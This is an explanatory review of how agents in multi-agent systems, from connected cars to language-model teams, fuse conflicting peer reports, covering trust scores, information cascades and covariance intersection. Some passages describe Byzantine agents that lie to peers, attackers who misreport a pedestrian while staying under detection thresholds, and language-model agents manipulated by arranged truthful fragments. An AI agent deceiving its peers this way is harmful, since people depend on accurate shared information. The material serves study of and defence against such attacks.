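# Misleading and conflicting information from peers in multi-agent systems: how agents should weigh it, and how trust and fusion safeguards work

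## When a peer's report contradicts what an agent observes

A multi-agent system is a group of robots, vehicles or computer programs that work on the same task or in the same place and exchange information. Each member is an *agent* that observes, communicates and acts, and the agents whose messages it receives are its *peers*. Examples include warehouse robots, connected cars and teams of language models (the programs behind chatbots). Agents exchange messages because no single agent can observe everything its decisions depend on.

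Peer reports can greatly improve an agent's view of its surroundings. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, simulated a motorway on which half the vehicles broadcast lists of the objects around them. A car using only its own sensors correctly located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other traffic hid the rest. With error-free messages from peers, the figure rose to about 98% and stayed there at longer distances. With heavy sensor noise, the two figures fell to roughly 50% and 75%, and fusing the noisy peer reports also produced "ghost" vehicles that did not exist.

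An agent's *local evidence* is what it has observed or worked out without messages from peers. A *shared signal* is information that reaches several agents from one source, such as a broadcast, a common memory or a majority answer. *Fusion* combines local evidence with information from peers into one estimate or decision.

In the simplest kind of fusion, an agent takes a weighted average of its own observation and its peers' estimates. The robots in *DGF-Asym* (Husain and Kaiser, 2026) multiply their own observation by a self-weight between 0 and 1 and give the remaining weight to the average of their peers' estimates. If every robot sets its self-weight to 0, no new observation enters the group's estimate, and the group stops responding to the world. Peers cannot correct a robot whose self-weight is 1. The self-weight therefore has to lie strictly between 0 and 1, but it is difficult to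 say what it should depend on.

### A pedestrian on the crossing

Suppose an automated car approaches a crossing where, at that hour, the chance of finding a pedestrian is 0.1. The car's camera detects 90% of pedestrians in view and gives a false alarm on 5% of empty crossings. It reports "clear". A second car, on the far side of the junction, has a slightly better system, with 95% detection and 5% false alarms. It reports "occupied". (The numbers are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

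An agent can use Bayes' theorem to combine its own observation with the peer's report. The theorem is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of getting that evidence if a pedestrian is at the crossing divided by the probability of getting it if the crossing is empty.

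- Starting odds: 0.1 / 0.9 = 0.111
- Camera reports "clear": 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.105
- Peer reports "occupied": 0.95 / 0.05 = 19
- Combined odds: 0.111 × 0.105 × 19 = 0.222
- Probability of a pedestrian: 0.222 / 1.222, or about 18%

On the camera's evidence alone, the probability that the crossing is occupied would have been about 1.2%. The peer's message raises it about fifteenfold, to roughly 18%, so the crossing is still probably empty even though the peer has the better sensor. This is because the two reports nearly cancel, and together they only double the initial odds of one to nine.

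If a van blocks the camera's view of the crossing, the camera will report "clear" whether or not anyone is there. The report's likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and it no longer affects the odds. The odds become 0.111 × 19 = 2.11, a probability of about 68%, even though the peer and its message are the same as before.

In another case, there is no van, but there is a 20% chance that the peer is reporting at random, sending "occupied" half the time regardless of the facts. The probability of an "occupied" report is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86 when a pedestrian is there and 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14 when the crossing is empty. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 6.1, which lowers the combined odds to 0.072 and the probability that a pedestrian is there to about 7%. This modest doubt about the peer reduces the likelihood ratio by about two thirds, almost entirely because the false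 alarm rate nearly triples.

The same report from the same peer thus supports a probability of 7%, 18% or 68%, and no fixed weight could produce all three. The right weight depends on what the agent and the peer could each see and on how reliable the peer is, neither of which the agent can learn from the two reports alone.

The multiplication also requires the two reports to be independent given the true state of the crossing, but an error by one car often makes an error by the other more likely.

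Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a very similar scene in which five vehicles disagree about whether a crossing is free. They ranked the vehicles by how much of the crossing was in view and how many pixels the pedestrian filled in the camera image. For one of the two vehicles that reported "free", the pedestrian filled no pixels, so its report was worth no more than that of the camera behind the van. Under their rule, a vehicle gives up its belief only if every better-placed vehicle it consults contradicts it. When vehicles consulted two better-placed peers, the rule corrected both mistaken vehicles.

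### What a peer can send

How well an agent can judge a peer's report depends on the report's form. In *collaborative perception*, vehicles or roadside units share what they sense, and this information can be combined at three stages. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) surveys methods for each. In *early fusion*, vehicles send raw sensor data. In *intermediate fusion*, each vehicle runs its data through a neural network and sends the resulting features, which are arrays of numbers that summarise the scene. In *late fusion*, each vehicle sends its conclusions, such as a list of detected objects with their positions.

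Raw data would let the first car run its own detector on the second car's view of the crossing, but sending it takes far more bandwidth. *SGCP* (2026) puts early fusion at over 100 megabits per second for each link, against typically under 10 for late fusion. Features are more compact, but *SimBEV2X* (2026) notes that all vehicles must use the same feature extractor, and that performance drops sharply when the extractors differ. Conclusions take little bandwidth and can be shared between any two makes of car. But the evidence behind them stays with the sender, so the sender's errors, in the words of *SafeCoop* (2025), "propagate with limited opportunity for correction". A car that receives only "occupied" can accept or discount the report, but it cannot re-examine the sender's data.

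Standards bodies have nonetheless chosen to have agents exchange conclusions, mainly because radio spectrum is limited. The specification from the European standards institute ETSI (2023) makes up for some of the lost information. A message should include at least each object's detection time and position, and the sender can add its sensor types, their fields of view and the regions in which it would have noticed something. A receiver can use these details to work out whether the sender could have seen the crossing and how long ago it looked. However, the sensor information is optional, and a dishonest sender can falsify it.

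Language models have a similar choice. They usually exchange text, but they can also exchange internal states, which is called *latent communication*. These can be *hidden states*, the numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next, or a *KV cache*, the keys and values that a model stores at each layer for the text it has processed. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen works on latent communication, notes that one token (a word or part of a word) conveys at most about 17 bits and leaves out the alternatives the model had considered, whereas a single hidden state can hold over 40,000 bits. This comparison overstates the advantage of latent communication, because a hidden state may not use all of its capacity and a longer text conveys more than one token does. Latent communication also has clear drawbacks, since people cannot read the messages and the receiving model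 needs an architecture compatible with the sender's.

### Why reports conflict

A disagreement between an agent and its peer can have at least six causes: different viewpoints, ordinary sensor error, stale data, copied information, a fault, or a lie. Distinguishing them matters because the remedy for one can be useless or harmful for another.

When an agent and its peer have different viewpoints, both may be right about what they saw, even if their reports conflict. Neither then deserves less trust, and the remedy is to establish what each could see. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also applies this principle to missing reports. It describes SABER, a method for scoring how far to trust each vehicle, which counts a missing report against an object's existence only if the sender had declared that spot visible.

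The likelihood ratios already account for ordinary sensor error, so an agent should weigh the peer's report rather than exclude the peer. Position errors need more care because they can look like errors about whether an object exists. In the motorway simulation by Mohammadisarab and colleagues, noisy position measurements sometimes kept the software from recognising that two reports referred to the same vehicle, so it created a duplicate.

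Stale data were correct when the peer collected them. The remedy is a time stamp and an expiry time. Husain and Kaiser's robots delete any estimate more than 25 seconds old, which suits a task where the goal stays put for 500 seconds. A crossing needs a shorter limit, because the pedestrian could come and go within 25 seconds.

Copied information is harmful when an agent mistakes it for independent agreement. Suppose a third car relays the second car's "occupied" report without having looked. If the first car treats this as new evidence, it multiplies the odds by 19 again and gets 81%, but the correct figure is still 18%. This error is called *double counting*, treating one piece of evidence as several because it arrived by several routes. The only reliable way to prevent it is to know where each report came from.

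Agents can also reach the same false conclusion without copying each other. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026), five separate agents read the same social media feed, made up of truthful fragments arranged to suggest a rumour that none of the fragments established. In one feed about a siege, a count of 13 people appeared next to reports of hostages, and three of the five agents accepted that there were 13 hostages. Across 1,090 rumours, acceptance stayed above 50% even with majority voting, which added little because all five votes were based on the same evidence.

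A fault is a lasting, unintentional breakdown, such as a dead sensor. Husain and Kaiser model a faulty robot as one that reports locations at random, much like the 20% case above, and let the fault move from robot to robot during a run. Lowering trust in a faulty peer is the right response, provided trust can recover after a repair.

Lies are harder to handle than honest errors because the sender chooses them for their effect. The worst case is a *Byzantine agent*, one that may send anything, including different messages to different peers. Such an agent can report a hundred parked cars correctly and misreport the one pedestrian who matters, so random noise is a poor model of it. Liu and colleagues try to tell lies from honest errors by their patterns. In the simulated traffic they studied, honest errors were mostly brief and mostly concerned objects more than 50 metres away, while an attacker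 who wants to cause a collision has to keep misreporting a nearby object. They cite a tracker, running at 30 frames per second, that drops an established object only after 60 missed detections in a row, which takes two seconds. An attacker could escape notice by lying more briefly, but would then usually achieve less.

The receiver cannot identify which of these causes applies from a single message, because "occupied" reads the same whether it comes from a better viewpoint, an old observation or a malicious sender. It also needs a history of the peer's reports, knowledge of what the peer can see, or reports from other peers for comparison. ETSI notes that enough independent sources may expose manipulated data, but the hostage example shows why "independent" should be read strictly.

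### Following a wrong peer, ignoring a right one

When an agent disagrees with a peer, it can err by following a peer that is wrong or by ignoring one that is right. Several research groups draw this distinction under different names. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, define *Resistance* as the rate at which a language model keeps its correct answer when its peers unanimously assert a wrong one, and *Receptivity* as the rate at which it gives up a wrong answer when its peers unanimously assert the right one. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, count *harmful revisions*, from right to wrong, and *beneficial revisions*, from wrong to right.

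A safeguard that makes an agent ignore all its peers can get a perfect score if it is tested only against wrong peers. Hussain and Nielbo found that a prompting method called Reflection raised Resistance by 7.9 percentage points on a broad test of knowledge but lowered Receptivity by 15.3 points. If abandoning a right answer is as bad as rejecting a correction, Reflection helps overall only when correct models meet wrong peers at least about twice as often as wrong models meet correct peers.

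Trust scores for vehicles also need testing on both attackers and honest peers, because a system that flags every peer will catch every attacker. Liu and colleagues therefore report the share of attackers that SABER flags and the share of honest peers it flags by mistake.

Saidi and colleagues separate the errors that collaboration introduces from those it corrects. They simulated 20 agents whose individual beliefs were wrong 52.7% of the time. Majority voting introduced 50% errors and corrected 8%, while deferring to two better-placed expert agents introduced 2% and corrected 50.8%. This is weaker evidence against majority voting in general than it seems, because a group whose members are wrong more often than not will usually vote for the wrong answer, and the simulation gave higher-ranked agents lower error rates by construction. The more informative result is that corrections fell when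 more experts had to agree before an agent changed its mind, to 46.7% with three experts and about 33% with four, even though the experts were good.

How to balance the two errors depends on how bad each one is. Suppose the car's designers count a missed pedestrian as ten times as bad as a needless stop. The car should then brake when the probability of a pedestrian is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. It brakes at 18% and drives on at 7%, so its doubt about the peer determines whether it brakes. With a ratio of a hundred to one, which is surely more realistic, the threshold is about 1% and the car brakes in every case. But a car that brakes at every stray report is also dangerous, and people will soon stop wanting to use it.

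### Trust estimation, fusion rules and gates

*Trust estimation* means judging how reliable a peer is. The agent keeps a *trust score*, a number for a peer or for one of its claims, and uses it to weight or exclude what the peer sends. In Husain and Kaiser's method, a robot gives a peer more weight if the peer's estimate from ten seconds ago is closer to the robot's current estimate than the robot's own estimate from ten seconds ago. The robot doesn't need to know the truth, but the method relies on the group's estimates moving towards it. If they are moving towards an error, the robots will give more weight to the peers that reached the error first. SABER keeps a separate score for a peer's reports on each suspicious object and uses the lowest to cap the peer's overall trust, so accurate reports about parked cars cannot make up for a false one about a pedestrian.

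A *fusion rule* determines how pieces of evidence are combined once they have weights. Examples include multiplying likelihood ratios, majority voting, and weighted averaging. Robust averaging limits the influence of extreme values. The searching agents in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) update on their own observations first and then add their peers' beliefs, giving more weight to more confident senders. This works as long as confidence goes with accuracy, but it gives extra weight to a peer that is confidently wrong.

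A *gate* controls whether, or how strongly, a message enters fusion. It can be a simple rule, such as rejecting reports that are too old or concern places outside the sender's view. It can also be a learned component of a neural network. In *layer-wise fusion*, for example, the model sets how much of a peer's hidden state to admit separately at each layer.

Most real systems combine these safeguards, but a good one does not make up for a bad one. In the pedestrian example, the 20% doubt is a trust estimate, the multiplication is the fusion rule, and a check on the time stamp would be a gate. A car could estimate the second car's reliability perfectly and still reach 81% by counting a relayed message twice. A gate that rejects every report contradicting the camera would work well on a clear day but fail when the van blocks the camera's view and the peer's report is the only evidence.

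In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) reviewed attacks and defences for robots that run on large general-purpose models. They judged that trust between agents had received comparatively little study.

The evidence on how well these safeguards perform comes from mathematical theory, simulations, security tests, controlled experiments on language models, and records of real failures. Theory shows what must happen if its assumptions hold, while tests and experiments show what happened under conditions chosen by researchers. Records of failures show what happens in actual use, but they rarely include a comparison that would establish the cause.

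## Theory of social learning: how a shared signal can displace private evidence

An agent can weigh every message correctly and still ignore accurate evidence of its own. A group of such agents can settle on a wrong answer even when its members together have enough evidence to find the right one, and even if none of them lies, breaks down or reasons badly. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s as part of the theory of *social learning*. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) defines social learning as updating beliefs by observing others' actions, observing the results of those actions, or talking with others.

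### How a cascade starts

Two papers from 1992 founded the field. Banerjee's *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* showed that people who choose in turn may copy others instead of using their own information, and that the group does worse as a result. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, gave the effect its usual name. In an *informational cascade*, an agent does best to follow the agents before it, regardless of its own information.

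Their basic example concerns people deciding whether to adopt some behaviour, but it works just as well with robots. Suppose robots arrive one at a time at a fork. One corridor is open and the other is blocked, and initially each is equally likely to be open. Each robot has a sensor that picks the open corridor with probability p = 0.7, and the sensors' errors are independent. A robot sees which way the earlier robots went, but not what their sensors indicated or whether they got through. If both corridors seem equally likely to be open, it tosses a coin.

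- The first robot follows its sensor, so its choice reveals its reading.
- The second robot goes the same way if its sensor agrees. If its sensor disagrees, the two readings cancel and it tosses a coin.
- If the first two robots went different ways, the third learns nothing from them and follows its own sensor. If both went left, the third goes left too, even when its sensor indicates right.

That last step follows from Bayes' theorem. If the left corridor is open, the first two robots both go left with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3/2) = 0.595. If the right corridor is open, they both go left with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7/2) = 0.195. Their choices therefore favour left by a ratio of 3.05. A contrary reading from the third robot's sensor divides this ratio by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which leaves 1.31. The left corridor is still more likely to be open, with a probability of about 57%.

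The fourth robot knows that the third would have gone left regardless of its own evidence, so the third robot's choice gives it no new information. The fourth robot therefore faces the same calculation as the third and also goes left, as does every robot after it. The record of earlier choices has become a shared signal that overrides each robot's local evidence, so the group has stopped learning even though all its sensors still work.

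Cascades start early. With p = 0.7, the chance that none has begun is 21% after two robots and 4% after four. On average, the whole line relies on the choices of its first two or three members. Bikhchandani and colleagues derived the long-run probability that a cascade is correct as p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]. For p = 0.7 this is 75%, so a quarter of cascades lead every later robot into the blocked corridor.

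A robot with no peers would be right 70% of the time, so a thousand predecessors add only about five percentage points. Pooling the sensor readings would do far better. The majority is right 78% of the time with three readings, about 90% with nine, and about 98% with twenty-five.

The exact figure depends on how the robots break ties. If a robot always follows its own sensor when the evidence is even, two matching choices reveal two matching readings, and about 84% of cascades are correct. The loss remains, though, because what is best for one robot conflicts with what is best for the line. If the third robot optimizes only its own route, it will follow its two predecessors even when its sensor contradicts their choice, because following the sensor would slightly lower its chance of getting through. But following the sensor would also give every later robot another piece of evidence.

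Bikhchandani and colleagues proved that cascades also arise in a broader model where signals can take any finite number of values. The probability that a cascade starts approaches one as the line of agents grows. Having only a few actions to choose from matters more than the number of signal values. The paper cites a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when agents can choose from a continuous range. A robot that could go slightly further left or right would reveal how strong its evidence was, which others can't tell from its choice between two corridors.

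### Sharing evidence instead of conclusions

Suppose that the first nine sensors indicate left, left, right, right, right, left, right, right and right. If the robots see only each other's choices, all nine go left. If they see each other's readings, the fifth robot finds three readings for right against two for left and turns right. By the ninth robot the count is six to three, which gives the right-hand corridor a probability of 93%. Bikhchandani and colleagues found that, in general, the two groups behave identically until a cascade would begin. After that, only the group that shares its readings can correct itself.

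The nine choices also look much more convincing than they are. An observer who double counted, by treating them as nine independent reports, would put the odds in favour of left at about 2,000 to 1, but the choices support odds of only 3 to 1. The robots in the model avoid this mistake because they can work out when the cascade began, but they still don't have the missing readings.

Private evidence can include an agent's own conclusions as well as raw sensor data. A car that broadcasts a list of objects detected by its own sensors is sharing a private signal, even though the list is a conclusion in the sense of late fusion. The signal is no longer purely private when the list also contains objects the car learned of from peers, or when a language model answers only after reading everyone else's answers. An agent can avoid this mixing by reporting its local evidence separately from its final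 decision.

A group that can observe only choices could instead delay showing them. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that the group may do better if the first few agents all choose before anyone sees the others' choices. If nine robots choose without seeing one another's choices, each is right 70% of the time, and the tenth can follow a majority that is right 90% of the time. The first nine each lose a few percentage points of accuracy, which is worthwhile if many more robots will choose after them.

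### What breaks a cascade

A cascade rests on so little evidence that a little more can break it. Suppose every robot hears a public announcement that the right-hand corridor is open. With p = 0.7, the announcement can break the cascade if its source is right more than 57% of the time. The next robot will then go right if its own sensor agrees with the announcement and left if it doesn't, so its choice is informative again. This holds whether ten robots or a million have already gone left, provided the robots know that all those choices together give no more evidence than the first two. Robots that counted each choice as independent evidence would need much stronger evidence to change course.

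A better-informed latecomer has a similar effect. A robot whose sensor is right more than about 75% of the time should trust that sensor over the cascade, and if later robots know how good the sensor is, they can learn from that robot's choice. The same robot would do harm if it went first. Suppose the first robot's sensor is right 71% of the time and all the others 70%. The second robot always does best to follow the first, so the whole line copies a single reading and is right 71% of the time. If the first robot's sensor is right only 69% of the time, the second robot trusts its own, later robots get more evidence, and the line's long-run accuracy rises to about 80%. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that it may be better for a group if its best-informed members decide last. They find it hard to see how such an order would arise by itself, but a designer of robots could impose it.

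Releasing public information repeatedly works best. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the probability that a correct cascade has formed by the thousandth agent when each signal is correct with probability 0.75. It is 0.81 with no public information, 0.86 if an average of one extra signal of the same accuracy becomes public along the way, and 0.98 with ten. When the other robots know that a robot is following its own sensor, its action reveals such a signal. A designer could therefore get nearly the same benefit by telling about one robot in a hundred to ignore the others.

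The paper's real-world evidence is weaker than its mathematics. In one example, a New Mexico village with 84 maize growers, the share planting a new hybrid rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947. By 1949 it had fallen to 3%, after the growers decided that the hybrid tasted worse. This may have been a cascade that broke, but the villagers had eaten the maize, so they were learning from results as well as from their neighbours.

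Bikhchandani and colleagues show that a noisy public announcement before the first choice can leave some later agents worse off, because it makes the first choices less informative. Once a cascade has begun, an announcement benefits everyone, because agents' choices no longer reveal new information that it could suppress.

### When agents also want to match each other

In the cascade model, the other robots' choices matter to a robot only as clues to which corridor is open. Often agents also need to coordinate. Rescue robots may need to gather in one place, and cars may need to agree on who goes first. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied this situation with financial markets in mind and found that the need to coordinate gives agents a further reason to neglect their own evidence. The agents in their model all act at once, so none of them can copy an earlier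 choice.

Suppose that a large team of rescue robots must each choose a position near a casualty. Every robot has its own sensor estimate of where the casualty is, and all of them receive the same broadcast estimate. The *precision* of an estimate is one divided by the variance of its error. Let a be the precision of the broadcast, b the precision of each sensor, and r (between 0 and 1) the weight that a robot puts on being close to the others instead of close to the casualty. The robot's best position is then

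(1 − r) × its estimate of the casualty's position + r × its estimate of the team's average position.

If r = 0, the robot weights its two sources by their precision, and the broadcast gets a/(a + b). With a = b = 1, that is one half. Now let r = 0.5. The broadcast is useful twice over, since it is evidence about the casualty and it also reached every other robot. The sensor estimate is a poorer guide to what the others will do. If the others give the broadcast a weight of one half, a robot does best to give it 0.625. But the others reason in the same way, and the best response to 0.625 is 0.656, then 0.664, and so on. The process settles at

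a / (a + b(1 − r)),

which is two thirds. If the broadcast is 10 metres out and the sensor errors average to zero, the team will on average stand 6.7 metres from the casualty instead of 5. With r = 0.9 the weight is 0.91, and the team ends up about 9 metres away.

Every robot here is rational and knows exactly how precise the broadcast is. Each still gives its own sensor some weight, unlike a robot in a cascade, but less than the sensor's evidence about the casualty justifies.

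A more precise broadcast can therefore make the team worse off, because the robots rely on it more while it is still imprecise. Morris and Shin measure welfare by the expected loss, which is the average squared distance from the truth. In their model, a small increase in the broadcast's precision lowers welfare when a/b is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is possible only if r is above one half. The table compares the expected loss for r = 0.75 and b = 1 with the loss if the robots weighted the two sources by precision alone.

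| Precision of broadcast compared with a sensor | Loss when robots try to match | Loss when they weight by precision alone |
|---|---|---|
| No broadcast | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One eighth | 1.33 | 0.89 |
| One half | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Equal | 0.68 | 0.50 |

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that the result supports more disclosure by central banks, although many readers had taken it as an argument for less. The expression (2r − 1)(1 − r) has a maximum of one eighth, at r = 0.75, so making public information more precise can do harm only when its error variance is over eight times that of private information. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on data than any private forecaster. If the two sources are equally precise, agents are always better off with the public signal than without it.

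Svensson's argument about central banks doesn't carry over to robots, although the algebra is right, because a robot beside the casualty may well have a better view than the source of the broadcast. Eight times the variance is also less extreme than it sounds, because the typical error is only 2.8 times as large. A sensor accurate to 1 metre and a broadcast accurate to 3 metres would meet the condition at r = 0.75.

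Morris, Shin and Tong, in a reply under the same title, accepted Svensson's conclusions but noted that the original model assumes independent errors. In their example, r = 0.5 and the private signals share part of their error. A central bank can publish either an estimate with an error variance of 0.5, which contains some of that shared error, or a noisier estimate with a variance of 1, whose error is independent. The expected loss is 0.39 with the more precise estimate and 0.35 with the noisier one. However, one of the bank's sources contains the shared error at twice its strength in the private signals. If the strengths were equal, which Svensson considers the sensible benchmark, the loss from publishing the bank's best estimate would fall to 0.20.

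The best weight on the broadcast also depends on what counts as a loss. In Morris and Shin's model, matching others is zero-sum, so it has no value for the group as a whole. A rescue team, however, may gain from staying together, which would justify some extra weight on the broadcast. If only the team's average position matters, the ideal weight is much lower, because individual sensor errors tend to cancel in the average but the broadcast's error does not. Nine robots with a = b should then each give the broadcast a weight of only one tenth.

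Some teams need to spread out instead, such as robots searching different parts of a building. Morris and Shin show that agents who want to avoid each other make the opposite mistake and put too much weight on their private signals.

### Experiments on people

Economists have tested the cascade model on people many times, usually with coloured balls. In Anderson and Holt's classic experiment, published in 1997, one urn held two light balls and one dark ball, and another held one light and two dark. The experimenters picked an urn at random. Six people took turns privately seeing one ball drawn from it and then announcing which urn they thought it was. Each draw pointed to the right urn two thirds of the time, and people who guessed correctly earned money. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses made one rational.

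This shows that people will go against their own evidence even when they have nothing to gain from conforming. (In Asch's conformity studies, by contrast, the correct answer was in plain view.) But it doesn't show that they were using Bayes' theorem. Someone who counted the earlier guesses, added the ball they had just seen and went with the majority would usually have made the same guess.

*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 such experiments, with 29,923 decisions by 2,813 people, and estimated from the data how often it was right to contradict one's own signal in each situation. When following others was the better choice, people did so less than half the time. The average participant went against a private signal only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 would have justified doing so. An earlier version of the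 paper reported that people earned only 53% of what they could have earned in these situations.

Part of this apparent stubbornness came from the method. Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) pointed out that Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from how often they were right in each experiment. With small samples, this estimate can differ a lot from the true accuracy, which the participants had been told. When Ziegelmeyer and colleagues applied the method to hypothetical players who understood the game and made only random slips, those players also looked biased.

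They then repeated the analysis with the true accuracies, on 30,683 decisions that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's. By this measure, people made the better choice 60% of the time when they should have followed others, compared with 44% in the earlier analysis, and 92% of the time when they should have followed their own signal. People switched to following others at odds of about 1.6 to 1. The bias cost them little, since they earned 87% of the possible amount in the first case and 93% in the second. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 observations, the same researchers found hardly any bias towards one's own signal.

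The bias towards private evidence thus seems real but modest in the pooled data, and it depends on the situation. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026), which reviews the laboratory work, cites a 2022 finding that people overweight their own signal only when it conflicts with what others did. In other experiments, people made the opposite error and gave up a precise signal too readily after seeing a handful of identical choices.

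A bias that slightly hurts the individual can help the group. Suppose each robot at the fork follows its own sensor reading unless the odds against that reading are above 2.5 to 1, and all the robots know this rule. A cascade then starts only after one option leads by three readings, rather than after two matching choices, and its long-run accuracy rises from 75% to 93%.

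## Theory of estimation: combining dependent or contradictory estimates

Unlike the robots in the cascade model, real agents can seldom work out which earlier choices carry new evidence, because a message rarely comes with a full record of what went into it. The estimates an agent combines may therefore share evidence without the agent knowing. Two estimates may also be too far apart for both to be right.

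### Counting the same evidence twice

In the pedestrian example, the probability that someone was at the crossing rose from 18% to 81% when the first car counted a third car's relayed report as a new observation. One more relay would raise it to nearly 99% without anyone having looked at the crossing again.

Double counting gets worse when messages travel in loops. Suppose two robots each measure the distance to a doorway, with independent errors of variance 1. They exchange estimates and average them, which correctly gives a variance of 0.5. Both robots now hold the same estimate. If they keep exchanging it and treating it as fresh evidence, the variance they calculate halves each time. After ten exchanges the calculated variance is about 0.001, while the real one is still 0.5.

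One of the robots then takes a new measurement, again with variance 1. It should give this measurement a weight of one third, but the robots' earlier communication has led it to give a weight of only 0.1%. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Robust Fusion and Kalman Filtering Under Unknown Correlations* (Leonardos and Daniilidis, 2016) compares this effect to the spread of rumours.

In a small network, labelling each observation works well, because the first car can recognise the relayed report and discard it. In a large one, vehicles, roadside units and cloud services pass processed estimates in every direction, and Forsling, Noack and Hendeby (2024) point out in *A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* that it soon becomes impossible to track which sensor contributed what.

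Labels also miss errors that two agents have in common without having exchanged anything. *On the Equivalence of the General Covariance Union (GCU) and Minimum Enclosing …* (Bochardt and Uhlmann, 2010) gives the example of radars that all use the same approximate formula to convert their readings to map coordinates. Any error in the formula affects every radar, and the resulting correlation between their estimates may be impossible to calculate.

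### Covariance intersection

The standard method for combining two estimates when the correlation between their errors is unknown is *covariance intersection*, which Julier and Uhlmann published in 1997. Whatever the correlation, the method doesn't understate the error of the combined estimate, provided the two original estimates don't understate theirs.

Let the agent's own estimate x₁ have error e₁ with variance A, and let the peer's estimate x₂ have error e₂ with variance B. The agent gives them weights k and 1 − k. The variance of the combined error is then

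k²A + (1 − k)²B + 2k(1 − k)C,

where C is the covariance of the two errors, which the agent doesn't know. With A = B = 1 and equal weights, the result can be anything from 0 (the errors always cancel) to 1 (they are identical). In one dimension the agent could simply assume the worst. In two or three dimensions, no single value of C is the worst in every direction.

Covariance intersection gets rid of C. For any number ω between 0 and 1,

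(k e₁ + (1 − k) e₂)² ≤ k² e₁²/ω + (1 − k)² e₂²/(1 − ω),

because the right side minus the left side is a perfect square. Averaging both sides over all possible errors gives an upper limit on the variance of the combined error, k²A/ω + (1 − k)²B/(1 − ω). This is exactly the variance the agent would get from two independent estimates with the larger variances A/ω and B/(1 − ω). So the agent can inflate both variances and then proceed as if the estimates were independent, weighting each by its precision. The combined variance V and estimate x are

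1/V = ω/A + (1 − ω)/B

x = V × (ω x₁/A + (1 − ω) x₂/B).

For positions in two or three dimensions, A, B and V become *covariance matrices*, which describe the size of the error in every direction, and matrix inverses replace the divisions. The agent chooses the ω that makes V smallest, usually by minimising its trace (the sum of the variances) or its determinant.

The result is guaranteed to be *conservative*, also called *consistent*, as long as both inputs are. An estimate is conservative if its stated covariance is at least as large as its actual average squared error in every direction. The guarantee holds for any correlation and doesn't require errors to follow a bell curve. But it only concerns averages, so a particular estimate can still be far from the truth.

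A similar rule works for the pedestrian. If the first car raises the likelihood ratios of the two "occupied" reports to powers that add up to one, the combined ratio is 19^½ × 19^½ = 19, and the probability stays at 18%. The rule would also give 18% if the third car had looked for itself, when the correct probability would be 81%.

### The cost in precision

This loss comes with the guarantee, and in one dimension it is total. Graf (2026), in *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics*, takes two estimates, each with variance 1. Fusion assuming independence gives a variance of 0.5, but covariance intersection gives 1, so the peer's estimate contributes nothing. Forsling and colleagues show that with variances of 1 and 4, covariance intersection selects the better estimate and ignores the other.

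Covariance intersection does much better when the agents are good at different things. Suppose one car locates a pedestrian with variance 1 along the road and 9 across it, and a second car, on the side street, has the reverse. Covariance intersection gives a variance of 1.8 in both directions. This is twice the variance that would be justified if the cars' errors were independent, but far lower than the 9 that each car has in its weak direction. The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) use this method to merge their estimates of obstacle positions.

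Covariance intersection sometimes wastes information. Leonardos and Daniilidis start with a position estimate whose variance is 5 in each of two coordinates, and add a measurement of the first coordinate with variance 1. Covariance intersection returns variances of 3 and 6. The first is larger than the variance of the measurement alone, and the second has risen even though the measurement gave no information about that coordinate. Their own rule gives 1 and 5, but its guarantee is weaker because it covers the total variance and not the error in every direction.

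When nothing is known about the correlation between two estimates, no other formula can give a tighter bound than covariance intersection while keeping the full guarantee. *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, by Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues, proved this. *Conservative fusion of unbiased partial state estimates*, by Trumpf, Zamani and Manzie (2025), extended the proof to estimates that each cover only part of what the agent wants to know. Both results concern weighted sums of unbiased estimates. With three or more estimates, covariance intersection is not necessarily the best.

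### Using partial knowledge of the correlation

An agent that wants more precision therefore has to know something about the correlation, and it often does. For instance, the noise in two cars' cameras is usually independent even if both cars rely on the same map. *Split covariance intersection*, also due to Julier and Uhlmann, divides each variance into a part that may be shared and a part that is known to be independent, and inflates only the first part. If half of each variance may be shared, combining two estimates with variance 1 gives an estimate with variance 0.75.

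*Inverse Covariance Intersection*, by Noack, Sijs and Hanebeck, describes a rule of the same name that assumes instead that the two estimates share some information, as they would after an earlier exchange. The rule calculates an upper limit on the shared information and subtracts that limit. The rules compare as follows for the two cars at the junction.

| What the agent assumes about the two estimates | Combined variance in each direction |
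|---|---|
| Errors are independent | 0.90 |
| Some common information, amount unknown | 1.10 |
| Up to half of each variance may be shared | 1.35 |
| Any correlation is possible | 1.80 |

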